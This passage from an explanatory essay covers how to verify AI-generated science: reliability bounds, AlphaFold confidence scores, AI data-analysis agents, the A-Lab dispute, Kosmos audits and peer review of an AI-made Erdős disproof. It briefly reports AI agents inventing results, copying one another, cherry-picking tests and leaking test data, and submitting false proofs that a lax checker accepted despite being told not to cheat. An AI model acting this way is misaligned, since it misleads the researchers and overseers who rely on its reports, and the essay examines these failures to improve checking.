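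Knowing how a process works is therefore most useful when it shows whether something relevant will change between the tested cases and the next one. Partial knowledge can be enough. Nobody can read a rule directly from AlphaFold's billions of calculations, but scientists know that it learned from experimentally determined structures and that it compares each protein with related ones. Its developers found that accuracy fell substantially when there were fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare. Users therefore have reason to be careful with a protein that has few known relatives, even if AlphaFold's overall record is good.

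### What a clean record supports

Suppose somebody checks *n* results from a process and finds no mistakes. If the process fails with probability *p* each time, and the failures are independent, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 checked successes, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. A process that failed 1% of the time would produce 300 successes in a row only about 5% of the time, so the record is fairly strong evidence that the true failure rate is lower.

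| Checked results, all correct | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 97 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

A single failure in 300 raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

The row for 97 results applies to Lean's official kernel, whose perfect score in the Lean Kernel Arena would by itself support a false-acceptance rate below about 3%. The sceptical reader of the Riemann proof needed a rate below one in 100,000. Supporting that would take about 300,000 tests without a false acceptance. The most demanding systems would need even more testing. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

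The rule also assumes that the tested cases are a random sample of those the user cares about. For Babbage's engine, it gives a failure rate below three in 100 million just before the engine departs from the expected pattern. The calculation is right, but the first 100 million terms are not a random sample of all the terms. Testing ten terms picked at random from the first 200 million would be more informative than testing the first 100 million, because the chance that all ten would come before the change is only about one in 1,000.

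Babbage's engine can't jump ahead to a distant term, but people who test an AI system can usually choose varied cases. People wrote the arena's invalid proofs to expose particular faults, so those proofs are not a random sample either.

### Which record counts?

Suppose a program has predicted 3,000 protein structures correctly, and 30 of them were membrane proteins, which sit in the outer layers of cells. The next prediction is for a membrane protein. The full record supports a failure rate below 0.1%, but the record for membrane proteins supports only a rate below 10%. Both records are of the process that will produce the prediction. One could also describe that process more narrowly, as the program working on this exact protein, but then it would have no record.

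Under reliabilism, whether a belief is justified depends on the reliability of the process that produced it. But every process belongs to many types, broad and narrow, with different rates of success. Philosophers call the problem of choosing the relevant type the generality problem. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argued in 1998 that reliabilists had no principled way to choose.

Ferrario and colleagues offer part of an answer. They fix the task, the AI system, and the protocol by which people use it, so they can treat repeated uses as instances of one process. Fixing the system means that a new version needs new evidence, which matters because, as Mo notes, some companies change their models without notice. Fixing the protocol matters because a person working with an AI system is a different process from the system alone, and may be less reliable. Ferrario and colleagues cite an analysis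 of more than 100 studies in which such teams often did better than people alone, but on average did no better than the person or the AI alone, whichever was stronger.

This still leaves open how narrowly to define the task. "Predicting protein structures" and "predicting where a drug attaches to a receptor" are both tasks, and a process can do well on a task on average but badly on a particular group of cases. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach suggested using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics when facing a similar problem in probability. A narrower class resembles the new case more closely but usually contains fewer tests, so the bound is weaker.

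Deciding which differences matter also requires some knowledge of the subject or the mechanism. Sorting proteins by the number of related sequences makes sense because AlphaFold uses those sequences, whereas there is no reason to expect the day of the week on which a protein was submitted to affect the prediction. The generality problem may therefore have no purely statistical solution, but scientists can often make a reasonable choice.

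A system could also help by flagging its own doubtful results. In *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) argue that average reliability isn't enough, because a source can be reliable on average and still give no sign of its limits in a particular case. They want systems to indicate when an output is uncertain or outside their reliable range, and what the user should do about it.

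### AlphaFold's confidence scores

AlphaFold supplies this kind of information with every prediction. A protein is a chain of smaller units called residues, and AlphaFold gives each residue a score from 0 to 100, known as pLDDT. The score estimates how well the predicted distances between that residue and its neighbours would match an experiment.

When the true structure is available, scientists can calculate the real value, which they call lDDT. They take all the other residues within 15 ångströms of the one they are scoring (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and atoms are a few ångströms across at most). They then work out what share of the predicted distances is right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms, and average the four shares. For a residue with 20 neighbours, the calculation might look like this:

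| Allowed error (ångströms) | Distances within it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| 1 | 16 of 20 | 80% |
| 2 | 18 of 20 | 90% |
| 4 | 20 of 20 | 100% |
| Average | | 82.5 |

AlphaFold can't calculate the lDDT of its prediction for a new protein because it has no true structure to compare the prediction with. Its developers therefore trained a small part of the network to estimate the score. During training, the network predicted a structure, the developers' program calculated the real lDDT from the known structure, and the network learned to predict that score. For a new protein, it assigns probabilities to 50 ranges of possible scores and reports the average weighted by those probabilities.

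A pLDDT of 90 means that AlphaFold predicts a score of 90 for the distances around that residue, not that the structure has a 90% chance of being right. By convention, scores above 90 count as very high confidence, those from 70 to 90 as confident, and those below 50 as very low. In the set of human proteins that DeepMind published in 2021, 58% of residues scored above 70 and 36% above 90.

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with how often, or in this case how nearly, it turns out to be right. AlphaFold 2 did well in its developers' own test on 10,795 protein chains. The line that best fitted the results was

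actual score = 0.997 × predicted score − 1.17

so chains with a predicted score of 90 had an average actual score of about 88.6. But individual chains varied around the line. The correlation was 0.76, which means that the predicted scores accounted for about 58% of the variation in the actual ones. The score was nearly right on average, and a much less certain guide to any one protein.

Experiments have confirmed that some high-scoring predictions are wrong. Mo cites Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues (2024), who compared AlphaFold's predictions with 102 electron density maps from X-ray crystallography. Many matched closely, but even some predictions made with very high confidence had distorted shapes or parts in the wrong position. The correlation between prediction and map averaged 0.56, compared with 0.86 for the structures that crystallographers had published. This comparison favours the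 published structures, since scientists had fitted them to the same experimental data, but it still shows that high-confidence predictions can miss details that an experiment would reveal. Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses.

One reason for such errors is that pLDDT estimates accuracy only over short distances. Many proteins have two compact parts joined by a flexible link. AlphaFold can get the inside of each part right but place one part at the wrong angle, and nearly every residue would still deserve a high score. In 2025 Jacinto López-Sagaseta and Alejandro Urdiciain described a two-part protein in which some residues were more than 30 ångströms from where AlphaFold had put them. Another AlphaFold score, the predicted aligned error, estimates how far off one residue would be if the predicted and true structures were lined up at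 another. Users who look only at pLDDT miss this warning.

The scores also can't cover anything the prediction leaves out. AlphaFold 2 leaves out the small molecules that attach to many proteins and change their shape. AlphaFold 3 includes them but, as the analysis of receptors showed, often misplaces them. Its record on protein shapes is therefore the wrong record for judging where it places a drug, which is an example of the generality problem.

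In 2025, Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill ran a more revealing test. They altered the residues lining the pocket where a protein binds the molecule ATP, removing the interactions that normally hold ATP there. AlphaFold 3 and similar programs still tended to place ATP in the pocket, even when the altered residues filled much of the space. The programs seem to have relied partly on patterns from familiar proteins instead of the physics of binding. A record of correct predictions for natural proteins would not have revealed this, because the patterns and the physics usually lead to the same answer for those proteins.

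## AI-run data analyses and laboratory results

A proof assistant can check a theorem using only the proof and the axioms, but an empirical result also depends on events in the world. If an AI agent reports that a powder is a new compound, a person or a machine had to make the powder and measure it. If the measurement was bad or never happened, the report can be wrong even if every calculation in it is right.

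### The steps of an automated study

An automated study has at least five steps, and some are much easier to check than others. A well-known study of how analysts differ provides an example. It gave 29 teams of researchers the same football records and asked whether referees are more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. An AI agent answering that question would go through these steps:

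| Step | What the agent does | What a reviewer can check | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Obtains records of matches, red cards and skin tone | Compare some entries with match reports and photographs | The other entries |
| Cleaning | Drops incomplete records and combines others | Count what the agent removed, and put it back | The records may have had gaps for a reason |
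| Choice of model | Decides whether to adjust for a player's position or league | Try other reasonable choices | Nobody may know which choice is best |
| Code | Calculates the difference in red cards | Read the program and rerun it | The program may answer a slightly different question |
| Interpretation | Concludes that referees are biased | Look for other explanations of the difference | An explanation that nobody thought of |

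The code is the easiest part to check. A reviewer can rerun it and also test it on made-up matches in which skin tone has no effect. If it still regularly finds an effect, the code has a fault. The raw data are the hardest to check because the program processes invented records the same way as real ones.

Rerunning a study's code on its own data is different from replicating the study, which means collecting new data. A successful rerun shows that the numbers follow from the data, but not that the analysis was suitable or that the data are real.

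*When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) illustrates how much a rerun can miss. AI agents re-examined ten studies from a leading management journal and reproduced the original estimates of all ten. The agents then listed other choices the researchers could have made, discarded the invalid ones before calculating any results, and ran the analyses with the rest. In seven of the ten studies, 30% or fewer of the valid versions gave a statistically significant result in the published direction, including two studies in which none did. (By the usual convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time.) The direction of the effect was usually more consistent across versions than its significance. In three studies, the agents judged the researchers' own main choice invalid.

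The findings could still be true despite these figures, because a real effect can lose significance when an analysis uses less of the data. The agents' judgments about validity could also be mistaken. But a reviewer who only reran the code would have found nothing wrong with any of the ten studies.

### Same data, different conclusions

Of the 29 teams that analysed the football records, 20 found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran similar tests with AI agents. They used three datasets, including the football records, and told each agent which quantity to estimate. They also varied the language model and the instructions, telling some agents that the hypothesis was plausible, some that it was implausible, and others to look for evidence to support it.

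Another AI system audited the 4,946 runs and passed 67% of them, but even those reached opposite conclusions. In a study of American voters, some runs found that watching more television news was associated with a larger gap between people's ideology and their policy views, while others found a smaller gap.

Agents that Bertran and colleagues strongly encouraged to find support for the hypothesis reported it 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset, than agents told that the hypothesis was implausible. The audit reduced this difference but did not eliminate it. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had much less effect, so a researcher who mentions a hunch to an AI assistant probably does less harm than one who keeps asking for a better result.

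Gao and Xiao looked more closely at where such disagreements come from. They gave 150 agents ten years of trading records for a large American investment fund and asked about six trends, including whether trading volume had grown. The middle half of the agents' estimates of volume growth covered a range of 10.7 percentage points a year. Whether an agent counted the shares traded or their value in dollars explained 95% of the variation. If the number of shares traded stays the same while the price rises by 10% a year, the dollar value still grows by 10% a year. Among agents that made the same choice, that range was at most 0.25 points.

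Another question was whether the market had become more efficient. Many agents measured how well one price change predicts the next, using a number that is close to zero in an efficient market. If this number moves from −0.04 to −0.02, it rises but its absolute value halves. Some agents tracked the number itself and others tracked its absolute value, and the typical trends in the two groups had opposite signs.

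These agents could disagree without making mistakes because the questions were vague and each agent interpreted them in its own way. A reader who sees only one report sees only one interpretation. Running many versions and publishing them all would help, but someone has to think of the versions first. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of the 1,120 choices that Bertran and colleagues recovered were missing from their prepared list, and that a missing choice could change a conclusion. Repeating a single request also helps, since *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that language models wrote different analyses even when every setting was the same.

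Agreement among agents can also mislead. Gao and Xiao had the agents review one another's reports, which left the spread of estimates almost unchanged. When they then showed every agent the five top-rated reports, the spread shrank sharply, mostly because agents copied what they had read. In trial runs, before Gao and Xiao isolated the agents, some found other agents' output and copied it. Close agreement was therefore weak evidence that the answer was right, as it was with the logarithm tables copied from Vlacq.

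### Checking a sample of claims

A long AI-written report may contain more claims than anyone has time to check, so reviewers often check a few at random. Suppose that 5 of 100 claims are wrong and a reviewer checks 20. The first wrong claim has an 80 in 100 chance of being among the 80 that the reviewer leaves out. If it is, the second has a 79 in 99 chance, and so on. The chance that the reviewer finds no errors is

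(80/100) × (79/99) × (78/98) × (77/97) × (76/96) ≈ 0.32

The reviewer will therefore find no wrong claims in the sample about a third of the time, assuming they recognise every wrong claim they check. If they recognise only four out of five, this rises to 41%.

| Claims checked, out of 100 | 1 wrong | 5 wrong | 20 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 58% | 10% |
| 20 | 80% | 32% | 0.7% |
| 45 | 55% | 5% | Less than 0.001% |

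The table gives the chance of finding no errors. Spot checks are good at exposing a report with many errors, but they can easily miss a few. The reviewer would have to check 45 claims to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of five wrong ones. If only one claim is wrong, checking 45 will probably miss it, and the report's conclusion might depend on that claim.

Reviewers can do better by deliberately choosing some of the claims they check. Mo proposes automatic checks for everything, human checks of random samples and of anything suspicious, and a full review of high-stakes claims. Suspicious claims aren't always obvious, though. Gautam, Choi and colleagues watched 15 researchers work with AI tools and found that the tools' confident tone made it harder to see which outputs needed the most scrutiny (*How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*,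 2026).

An audit of the AI system Kosmos shows which kinds of claim deserve the most attention. Kosmos takes a dataset and a research goal, then works for up to 12 hours. In an average run it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked expert scientists whether each of 102 statements from three of the system's reports was right. Without seeing the code or papers behind a statement, the experts had to reproduce it with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature, which is a stricter test than rerunning the original code.

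The experts supported 79.4% of the statements. Only one set of whole numbers fits the percentages for the three types:

| Type of statement | Accurate | Number implied |
|---|---|---|
| Based on data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Based on the literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis or interpretation | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

Kosmos did worst at interpretation, the step that rerunning code can't check. Mitchener and colleagues think this is because Kosmos tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically important. The audit covered only 19 interpretation statements, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The system's developers ran the audit and chose the three reports, so an outside audit might give different figures.

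Each discovery in a Kosmos report rests on about 25 claims. If Kosmos's overall accuracy applies to these claims, about five of them will be wrong. A spot check would easily show that the report contains errors, but the reviewer would still have to find the other errors.

Outside researchers tested three Kosmos hypotheses about radiation biology in *When AI Does Science* (2025), comparing Kosmos's results with those from randomly chosen genes. The comparison matters because thousands of genes change together, so almost any set of them may seem to predict an outcome. One gene that Kosmos had identified passed the test. A set of 12 genes predicted the outcome modestly well but did not meet the researchers' threshold for a discovery.

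### Two studies that worked but did not convince

A report can draw an unsupported conclusion even if every number in it passes a check. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, and extra money for computing. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

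They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, for reasons other than the engineering. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, fixed most of the faults they encountered, and supplied code that reproduced every result. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data.

The weakness was in the reasoning. In one study, the agent looked for ways to detect when new data differ from the data a model can handle. It tried six measures based on the model's inner workings, found that none gave an advantage, and concluded that no measure of this kind would. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Six failures are weak evidence that an untested measure would also fail. In the other study, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The reviewer of that study thought the agent had hand-picked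 its examples without a clear reason.

Two studies are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one study with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failures. Newer models may do better, but the result shows that working, reproducible code is poor evidence of a sound conclusion, because these agents were good at producing such code and still failed.

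### The A-Lab's new materials

The best-known dispute about an automated laboratory was also about interpretation. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 novel compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted.

The A-Lab's robots mix powders, heat them and fire X-rays at the product. The X-rays scatter in a pattern that depends on how the atoms are arranged. AI models suggest which compounds could have produced the pattern. Other software then adjusts the proposed structures until their calculated pattern fits the measured one, a procedure called Rietveld refinement. If the sample seems to contain too little of the target compound, the system tries another recipe.

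Chemists at Princeton and University College London reanalysed the A-Lab's X-ray data and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*). They examined the original 41 products and two more added with human help. They thought the software had misidentified most of the products, and the few it identified correctly were already known. Some of the fits were very poor. In other cases, a mixture of known compounds explained the X-ray pattern better than the target did.

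The most common problem was disorder. A crystal is disordered when different elements occupy the same kind of position at random, instead of each having its own positions. Sodium and potassium can do this in a mixed crystal of sodium chloride and potassium chloride. The A-Lab team had picked its targets from a database that lists only ordered structures, so an ordered version of a known disordered material could look like a new compound. X-ray measurements may not distinguish the two if the elements have similar numbers of electrons. Leeman and colleagues judged that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered materials.

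They also objected that the A-Lab's software checked only whether the target could explain the pattern. To claim a discovery, chemists also need to check whether any known material could explain it equally well. A good fit to the target doesn't rule this out, because different structures can produce the same pattern.

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the group behind the A-Lab, replied in December 2023. According to Chemistry World, he offered further data to show that the A-Lab had made the compounds but agreed that a human could do a better refinement. He said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

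Nature published an *Author Correction* (2026) more than two years after the article. In it, Szymanski and colleagues explain that "novel" had meant new to the A-Lab's prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They reanalysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 successes, while the other four were inconclusive. They also removed a compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The article now reports 36 successes out of 57, and its title says "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials". A summary line above one online copy still reports 41 novel compounds.

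In the correction, Szymanski and colleagues largely concede the point about novelty, but not the one about identification. They say that in all 36 cases they could fit the X-ray pattern only by including the target. They count partly disordered versions of a target as successes, whereas Leeman and colleagues treat many of these as known materials, so part of the disagreement is about what counts as a success. Independent reviewers assessed the new analysis after publication, which makes it stronger than the A-Lab's original verdict. But it still relies on the original X-ray measurements, which can't settle the four inconclusive cases.

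*Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026), from the same group, describes a version of the A-Lab in which AI agents design experiments on materials that react with air.

The dispute shows why a discovery needs a separate check for novelty. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, only 38% had a documented method for checking whether a result was new.

### What records and plans add

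Outside chemists could challenge the A-Lab's results because its X-ray data were available. Gao and Xiao could test ten published studies because the original researchers had released their data and code. Released files let critics rerun the original analysis and also try a different one.

A provenance record goes further by showing where each result came from. For an AI-run study, Mo recommends recording the model version, instructions, settings, random seeds and every action the agent took. The record should also link each conclusion to the analysis and data behind it, so that anyone who finds a fault in a data file can see which conclusions it affects. Kosmos does some of this by linking every statement in a report to a piece of code or a paper.

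Records of an analysis can reveal faults that are hard to see in the finished paper. Mo cites a 2025 study in which Luo and colleagues examined two AI systems that write research papers. The systems sometimes picked tests that suited them, let test data leak into training, used the wrong measure of success, or reported only the best of several attempts. Readers could easily miss these faults, and Luo and colleagues needed the logs and code to detect them. In Bertran and colleagues' early trials, some agents wrote confident reports with entirely invented results. Others repeated published findings about the football data that they remembered from training. Only a record of what the agent ran could show that it had not done the analysis.

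The more analyses an agent runs, the more likely it is that at least one will look impressive by chance. If there is no real effect and an agent runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Analyses of a single dataset usually overlap, which lowers the figure, but an agent can run hundreds of them in an afternoon. A reader who sees only the best result can't tell how many others there were.

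Preregistration is meant to stop researchers from choosing the plan of analysis that gives the best result. They publish their question and plan before they see the data. Bertran and colleagues found some evidence that a detailed plan also reduces disagreement. When they gave AI agents the method one human team had documented for the football data, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's.

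A preregistered plan is less convincing if the data already exist, because someone could have an agent try a hundred analyses in private, then register the most favourable one and run it again. The date on the plan would be genuine, but it would prove very little. Preregistration therefore works best when the researchers have yet to collect the data, or when someone else holds the data until the plan is public. Even then, it only prevents researchers from changing a plan to suit the results, and the plan itself may still be bad.

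### Why someone has to measure again

Consistency checks can expose some false data, but no check within a study can show that anyone collected the data. For example, if 20 people each give a whole-number rating, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.47 is impossible. An average of 3.45 is possible, but someone could have invented it. Invented data can also pass more elaborate tests, because a program designed to imitate real measurements can generate numbers with a suitable average, spread and pattern of noise.

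Provenance records make it harder to fabricate data, but they don't rule it out. A log can show that an agent opened a file of readings, but not how the readings got there. If an instrument signs its output, reviewers can verify that the readings came from that instrument, though they can't tell from the signature whether the right sample was inside.

A new measurement can check a result without relying on the original data. If another laboratory follows the recipe and gets the same compound, the quality of the first laboratory's records hardly matters. A different kind of measurement is better still, since it is less likely to share an error with the first. For the A-Lab's products, chemists could measure which elements a sample contains as well as how it scatters X-rays. Even this may not be enough if the sample is a mixture, because many methods of measuring elements give only the average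 composition.

Kosmos provides an example of both kinds of check. It reported that certain genes become less active in ageing neurons in part of the mouse brain. The developers' own data-analysis agent confirmed this over several runs. They also looked at data that another research group had collected, and found the same trend but a smaller change. Repeating the analysis could not have revealed that the size of the effect was uncertain. (The two groups had used different techniques, which probably explains some of the difference.)

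New measurements are much less conclusive than a proof checker's result. Suppose that a replication succeeds 80% of the time if an effect is real and 2.5% of the time if it isn't. By the formula for the value of a check, a claim that had a 50% chance of being right has a 97% chance after a successful replication and still has a 17% chance after a failed one. A claim that started at 10% reaches only 78% after a successful replication.

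### The record of human research

Defenders of AI-run research can fairly reply that nobody replicates most human research either, and that the results are often disappointing when someone does. In the best-known attempt, published in 2015 and cited by Mo, the Open Science Collaboration repeated psychology experiments with new participants. Only 36% of the replications gave statistically significant results.

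This cannot fairly be compared with the 79.4% accuracy of Kosmos, because the psychologists collected new data, whereas the experts who checked Kosmos mostly tested whether its statements followed from existing data and papers. Those experts also did not grade a similar set of statements by human scientists. A fair comparison would require repeating a random sample of AI-run studies with new data, which neither the Kosmos audit nor the study by Kirgis and colleagues did.

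Data analyses are easier to compare, and those by AI systems look much like those by people. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) compared AI analyses of the football records with the original 29 reports, and found that 86% of the AI analyses and 76% of the human ones supported the hypothesis. The AI conclusions formed two tight clusters, while the human ones were more evenly spread. Gao and Xiao also found that agents explored a narrower range of methods than human teams had. A group of AI analysts may therefore understate how uncertain a result is.

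The poor record of human research is a reason to check more of it, but no reason to believe an AI-run study that nobody has replicated. The problem is harder for AI-run studies because agents have made analysis much cheaper but have not made most measurements much cheaper. Gao and Xiao's test of 150 agents took about 25 hours and cost $1,558, while the human study they modelled it on took about 27 person-years of work.

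## Peer review of AI-generated results

Most scientific results come without a certificate or a Lean proof, so the main check on them is peer review, in which a journal asks specialists to read a paper before deciding whether to publish it. This reading, like taking new measurements, still takes almost as much work as it used to. An AI system can write a long paper in a day, but a specialist may still need weeks to work through it.

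### How nine mathematicians reviewed one proof

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a famous conjecture by Paul Erdős. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n* (OpenAI, 2026).

Shrinking the grid gives more pairs of points at unit distance. In a large grid with a spacing of one unit, a typical point has 12 others at distance 5. Four lie along its row and column, and the other eight are 3 steps away in one direction and 4 in the other, which is a distance of 5 because 3² + 4² = 5². Dividing every distance by 5 turns all of these into unit distances, which makes about 6*n* pairs among *n* points. Larger grids allow better choices than 5, but the number of pairs still grows only slightly faster than *n*.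 Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. The model found arrangements with at least *n*¹⁺ᵟ pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero, for infinitely many values of *n*.

Outside mathematicians checked the model's proof, and nine of them wrote a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). It presents a shorter proof based on the model's, followed by comments from each of the nine. One of them, Daniel Litt, says OpenAI asked him to check the argument because he knew the number theory it used, and that he soon convinced himself it was right.

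They also simplified the argument into a short proof that readers can follow without the model's version. The model built its arrangements from number systems in which some primes split into factors. For example, if *i*, the square root of −1, counts as a whole number, then 5 splits into (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). The model's proof needed many such primes, but Will Sawin noticed that one is enough if the proof uses high powers of its factors. The short proof gives a δ of only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any positive δ disproves the conjecture. A separate refinement by Sawin gives 0.014.

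The reviewers also did things that no proof checker does. They found that the model's paper had failed to cite closely related work, including a stronger version of one of its constructions. Jacob Tsimerman explained why he had missed the answer in his own search for a counterexample. He had thought of using more and more complicated number systems but found the idea intimidating. Sawin examined whether the method would work on two related problems and found serious obstacles in both.

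However, a paper with nine names on it has not necessarily been checked independently by all nine people. Timothy Gowers writes that he lacks the background in number theory to assess the proof in detail, so he discusses what it shows about AI. Readers rarely learn this much about which reviewer checked what.

This proof attracted unusual attention because it was short and the problem was famous. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks people might have been less willing to check a longer argument in detail. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, describes the more common situation. A website that collects Erdős's problems has received dozens of AI-generated proofs, and no expert has volunteered to check many of them. Some of the people who submitted the proofs say they aren't qualified to check them. Assigning nine reviewers to each of the 372 groups of results that OpenAI published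 in October would have required 3,348 reviews.

### What good writing used to show

Bad writing used to help referees spot bad mathematics. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, Tao says that terrible mathematicians were also terrible mathematical writers, who emphasised the wrong things, but that "AI has broken that signal".

AI tools can make good writing useless to referees as a sign that a paper is sound. Suppose that half of all submissions are sound, and that 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones are well written. A well-written submission then has an 82% chance of being sound. If AI tools raise the well-written share of unsound submissions to 90%, that chance falls to 50%, the same as for submissions overall.

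*The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) calls mathematical writing partly a "residue of understanding". In Tao's examples, an author who struggled with a step might apologise for it, change notation or prove a small result with unusual care. These signs show a referee where to slow down. AI systems can remove them, so that hard steps look as easy as routine ones.

*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes three economic theory documents written with AI help. One looked like a finished set of proofs, ready for a referee, but no one had tested any of its claims numerically. The case shows that a document can look polished without having been checked, though the author doesn't claim that polished documents are generally worse.

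Referees have also relied on authors to get the details right. Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven University of Technology, says in an interview in *AI in math* (Vels, 2026) that this let reviewers focus on a paper's quality and importance. If reviewers can no longer assume that the author has checked everything, they have to read much more thoroughly, and Portegies is unsure that they will.

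Thorough reading can find errors that an excellent author has missed, but few papers get as much attention as Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem. Wiles announced the proof in 1993 after seven years of work, and a reviewer found a serious flaw that took him another year to repair.

### More papers than readers

Portegies says the number of AI-assisted manuscripts is increasing, though he gives no figures. Tao expects mathematics to move from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance", with proofs arriving faster than people can check them, explain them or work them into textbooks. If a journal receives 120 papers a month but its referees can handle only 100, it will have a backlog of 240 after a year. The referees could clear the backlog by spending less time on each paper, but they would probably miss more errors.

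One response is to shift work from referees to authors. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) argues that referees shouldn't have to tidy up unclear AI-generated arguments or find basic gaps that the authors could have found. Tao also wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove something and more for checking and explaining proofs.

*The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) doubts that checking large numbers of AI-generated papers will ever be prestigious. It also points out that when Tao explained the AI-generated counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, he disclosed that his explanations came from an AI system. Prestige may attract readers to famous results like that one, but it seems much less likely to attract them to hundreds of obscure ones.

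Busy reviewers may also approve work they haven't checked. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) asked 63 people to try an AI tool that drafts literature reviews and requires users to approve its work at several stages. Afterwards, 22 rated their trust in its summaries and reports "without additional human checking" at 4 or 5 out of 5, 22 chose 3, and 19 chose 1 or 2.

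This is weak evidence about referees. Islam and colleagues recruited mostly students and researchers in software engineering, through convenient channels such as LinkedIn. The participants used the tool for about 15 minutes, and none completed a full review. They only stated how much they trusted the output, so the study doesn't show how many would have skipped checking it.

The study gives a reason to doubt approval steps that a person can pass with a single click. Islam and colleagues suggest making users open a cited source or confirm particular claims at the stages where an error would do the most damage. Journals could similarly ask referees to list the steps they checked and those they took on trust.

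### Searching for something that passes

A check also gives less assurance if someone keeps trying until something passes. Suppose a check accepts 1% of wrong proofs and an AI system produces 500 wrong proofs of the same statement. If the check's decisions are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

The table gives this probability for stricter checks and shorter searches:

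| Wrong proofs tried | Check accepts 1% | Check accepts 0.1% | Check accepts 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 39% | 4.9% |

A reader who sees only the successful attempt may overestimate the process behind it, even though the check is as accurate on any single proof as before. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is right, and the check accepts every right proof and 1% of wrong ones. By the formula for the value of a check, the first proof to pass has only about a 9% chance of being right. If the statement is false, the chance is zero because no proof of it can be right.

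Readers therefore need to know about AI systems' failed attempts. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine reviewers of the unit distance proof, points out that the result doesn't show how often AI systems have claimed a proof and been wrong. OpenAI had tested its model on a collection of Erdős's problems. The First Proof project gives a fuller picture because it sets the problems in advance and reports failures too. According to Tao, experts refereed four AI systems' answers to ten unpublished research problems. For seven of the ten, at least one system gave an answer that needed no more than minor revisions.

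People, too, can keep submitting a paper until a journal accepts it. If each journal has a 20% chance of accepting a particular flawed paper, an author who tries up to five journals has a 67% chance of publishing it.

A difference engine doesn't search for outputs that will be accepted. A worn wheel may cause an error, but nothing makes the engine favor errors that a check would miss. Babbage did plan to rerun any page whose last number was wrong. This was harmless as long as most pages were right, because the first page to pass would then almost certainly be right.

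Developers often train language models by rewarding answers that pass a check, and users tell AI agents to revise their work until it passes. Both methods favour whatever the check accepts, including wrong answers, so a false-acceptance rate measured on ordinary errors may be much too low. Tao thinks generative AI is unusually good at finding the gap between a measure and what it is supposed to measure. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that in September 2026 Google DeepMind researchers saw AI agents submit false proofs that a light checker accepted.

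The best protection is a final check that the system has never been able to test its results against. If a second check accepts 1% of wrong proofs and has different weaknesses from the first, a wrong proof that passed the first check during the search has only a 1% chance of passing the second. This stops working if the system is told the verdict and tries again, because the second check then becomes part of the search.

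### AI systems as referees

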